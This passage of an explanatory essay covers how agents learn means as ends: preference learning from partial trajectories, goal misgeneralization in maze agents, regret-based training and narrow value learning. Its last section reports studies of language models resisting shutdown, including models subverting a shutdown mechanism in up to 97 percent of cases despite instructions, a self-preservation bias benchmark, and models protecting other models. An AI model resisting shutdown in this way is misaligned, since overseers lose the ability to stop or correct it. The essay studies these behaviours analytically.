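Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a remedy that changes what the program assumes about people. It gives each clip a score called the bootstrapped return:

score = sum of the rewards along the clip + V(final state)

The program fits both the reward function and V to people's choices. V accounts for what people expect to happen after the clip, and the agent then pursues only the reward.

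This works because a state adds its reward whenever a clip passes through it but adds its value only when the clip ends there. Suppose two clips both end with Marta at home without money, but in one she got her wages and lost them. Her future looks the same in both, so the value V of the final state cancels out. If Marta has no preference between the clips, the program can infer that wages give her no reward in themselves. Ruth would probably prefer the clip in which she had the money for a while.

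Marklund and Van Roy base the method on two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences between lotteries over endless courses of events. The second is that she has some picture of how events will continue after a clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. Her picture may be wrong, but the effects of any clip must eventually wear off in it. Someone who expects to die one day meets this condition, even for a choice such as emigration, if the model has a single state for being dead.

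From these axioms they prove that some pair of a reward function and a value function fits all her choices between clips, and that the reward function in any such pair ranks the lotteries as she does. Her choices can therefore reveal her goals even if she is wrong about how to achieve them.

They tested the method on simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One believed correctly that the robot couldn't pass through walls. The other believed that a robot leaving on one side would reappear on the opposite side, and therefore valued all the corners highly. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both.

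When the clips in each pair ended in different squares, the program needed roughly 15,000 comparisons, or about 600 per square, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale where rewards ran from 0 to 1. Learning slowed further when the researchers multiplied one person's values by 2, 4 or 8, because her choices then depended more on what she expected afterwards than on what happened in the clip. Learning was faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same square, especially when the values were large.

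The simulated people chose exactly as the program assumed, but real people may not. Bradley Knox and others proposed in 2024 that people judge actions by their advantage, which is how good an action is compared with the best one available. The best action has an advantage of 0 and any other has a negative one. An agent that treats advantage as reward still makes the best choices, because advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, with value as the potential. But Knox and others found that agents did poorly in a set of simulated tasks when they had learned advantage only approximately, possibly because a small error can give them a net reward for going round in a circle.

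Advantage also depends on a person's beliefs. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right, and wrongly believes that it can get there quickly by leaving the grid on the left, so she chooses a clip in which it goes left. A program that uses the grid's actual rules, and is built on the assumption that she knows them, will infer that she wants something on the left. A program that fits V separately can attribute her choice to what she expects to happen next.

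Marklund and Van Roy compare what a program would learn from unlimited data under each combination of assumptions. The table shows whether the learned reward function matches the person's goals.

| What people really judge | Program assumes reward only | Program assumes advantage | Program assumes reward plus final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Advantage | Only if their beliefs are right | Only if their beliefs are right | Only if their beliefs are right |
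| Reward plus final value | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Fitting reward and value separately is the safest choice in the table, but it fails if people judge by advantage and have false beliefs. Some evidence suggests that people do judge by advantage. Mark Ho and others found in 2015 that people who trained an agent with rewards and punishments often used them to show how good an action was, not how much they liked its immediate result. People comparing clips may do something similar.

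### Keys and chests

An agent can also learn to pursue a means as an end when its reward function is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened but none for collecting keys, and opening a chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up.

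The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. It routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

Langosco and colleagues call such failures goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. They suggest the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it found keys more often than it got rewards. Its average scores were much lower in the new mazes, though part of the drop may be due to a shortage of chests. They don't report how often the agent chased useless keys.

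The agent behaved like the people who earned more chocolates than they could eat. As with Ruth's saving, the agent may have acquired a new final goal, or it may have been relying on an old estimate of what keys were worth, which it couldn't correct without further training.

Looking inside the agent might not settle the question. In another of the team's experiments, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated the value of each state. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right all 114 times it reached it. Its moves suggested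 it wanted to go right, even though the critic's estimates suggested it wanted to be at the wall.

When just 2 percent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent was much more likely to go for it. The problem with keys and chests was harder to fix. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a simpler version in which most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a few had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, the agent kept collecting too many keys until about 10 percent of the mazes had more keys than chests.

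One explanation is that standard training aims for a high average score. Suppose the best score in any maze is 1, and only 1 percent of mazes have surplus keys. An agent that pursues the wrong goal in those mazes loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop before correcting that goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training the agent on the mazes where its score fell furthest below the best possible, a gap called regret. They prove that an ideal version of this method keeps the agent's expected score close to the best possible, however the mix of mazes changes. The method resembles Amin and Singh's strategy of choosing each new maze to rule out as many goals as possible, but it is meant to teach a goal rather than discover one.

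In practice, regret-based training usually helped. In keys and chests, however, the most flexible method did worse than standard training when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own record. It treated the agent's highest score in a maze as the best possible one. But agents rarely got a high score by chance where chests were scarce, so the method underestimated how badly they were doing in the mazes that mattered. Given the true best scores, it worked even when only one maze in 100,000 had surplus keys.

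The method also requires someone to supply the right reward in the unusual mazes. That is easy with chests, but a program learning from Helen's choices may have no record of what she would do once she could afford the house.

### Learning means on purpose

Paul Christiano argued in 2015 that it might be useful for machines to deliberately learn people's instrumental goals. An "ambitious" learner would try to work out everything people value, including how they should weigh their own welfare against other people's. People are often unsure about such questions and answer them inconsistently. A "narrow" learner would look for people's clearer goals, such as acquiring resources, understanding the world better and staying in control of their AI systems.

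On this view, a machine could put all its ability into increasing Helen's wealth, let her decide how to spend it, and keep asking questions as her circumstances changed. Christiano admitted that a narrow learner might not be enough in the long run, because a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people would want to use them. But he thought narrow learning could achieve more than it first appears.

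In a later discussion, a critic asked how such a machine would notice that a means no longer served its end. If the dollar were about to collapse, for example, the owner might have to foresee that the machine would sell everything else for dollars, and retrain it in time. A defender of narrow learning agreed that by default the machine wouldn't notice. He hoped it could learn when to ask for guidance and keep its owner's options open in the meantime. He also expected people's priorities to change gradually, so a short delay would do little harm.

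That is a reasonable answer for changes in taste but a weak one for a currency crisis, when a few days can matter a lot. The critic also doubted that a machine could tell which options to keep open without knowing what they were for. She compared this to extending a large multiplication table without understanding multiplication. The defender replied that the machine would have some idea of people's final goals, for example that they don't want to die and prefer happiness to suffering, even if it couldn't turn this into a complete reward function.

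This reply is more convincing, but it means a narrow learner still needs some information about final goals. A machine can manage Helen's savings without learning exactly how much she wants a house. But if it has learned that she wants somewhere to live, it has a reason to stop collecting dollars when nobody will accept them for a house.

### Why a language model might avoid shutdown

Much of the recent work on what language models pursue concerns shutdown. Almost any task gives a system a reason to stay on until the task is done. Marklund and colleagues quote the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead".

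*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out a gap in this argument. Staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals without serving its goals as a whole. A system that wants to fetch the coffee may also want to do as its user says, and whether it resists shutdown then depends on how much weight it gives each goal.

Researchers have put this to the test by giving models tools, an unfinished task and a shutdown mechanism. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), the research group Palisade found that models subverted the mechanism to complete their task in up to 97 percent of cases, even with explicit instructions not to interfere. This is the highest rate, so it says little about how a typical model behaves. There are also at least three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions:

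| Why the model resists | A clear instruction says that shutdown takes priority over the task | The task is already finished |
|---|---|---|
| It thinks its user would rather have the task done | Allows shutdown | Allows shutdown |
| It gives the task more weight than the instruction | Resists | Allows shutdown |
| It wants to stay on for its own sake | Resists | Resists |

The explicit instructions make a misunderstanding less likely, but they don't rule it out. An instruction not to interfere with shutdown may leave it unclear what the model should do if shutdown would prevent it from finishing the task. And while the task is unfinished, we can't tell from the model's resistance whether staying on is a means or an end.

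*Existential Indifference* describes a 2026 benchmark by Migliarini and others in which a model has to decide whether new software should replace old software. The model is the old software in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. The researchers infer a bias towards self-preservation if the model invents switching costs when it would be replaced, but dismisses equivalent costs when it would be the replacement. A model that merely disliked disruption would give the costs the same weight in both roles. But a biased model might value survival for its own sake, or only because it expects to do the job better than its rival.

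*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions two other kinds of evidence. Using questionnaires, Perez and others (2023) found that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. These answers may only show what a model has learned to say. Potter and others (2026) studied cases in which models acted to preserve another model. A model's preference for avoiding its own shutdown can't directly explain this, so an observer who sees a model protect itself should also consider whether it tends to protect AI systems in general.

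In the same work, a small language model chooses between "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented shutdown scenarios. Choosing "KEEP" counts as shutdown avoidance, but the work notes that this does not show that the model has a goal of preserving itself.

Marklund and colleagues describe a stranger possibility, in which people want a system to shut down and it learns from their choices to value the steps that lead there. If it mistakes those steps for the goal, it may stay on to keep taking them. An observer might recognize this mistake if, for example, the system saved its files and closed its programs, then reopened them and started again.
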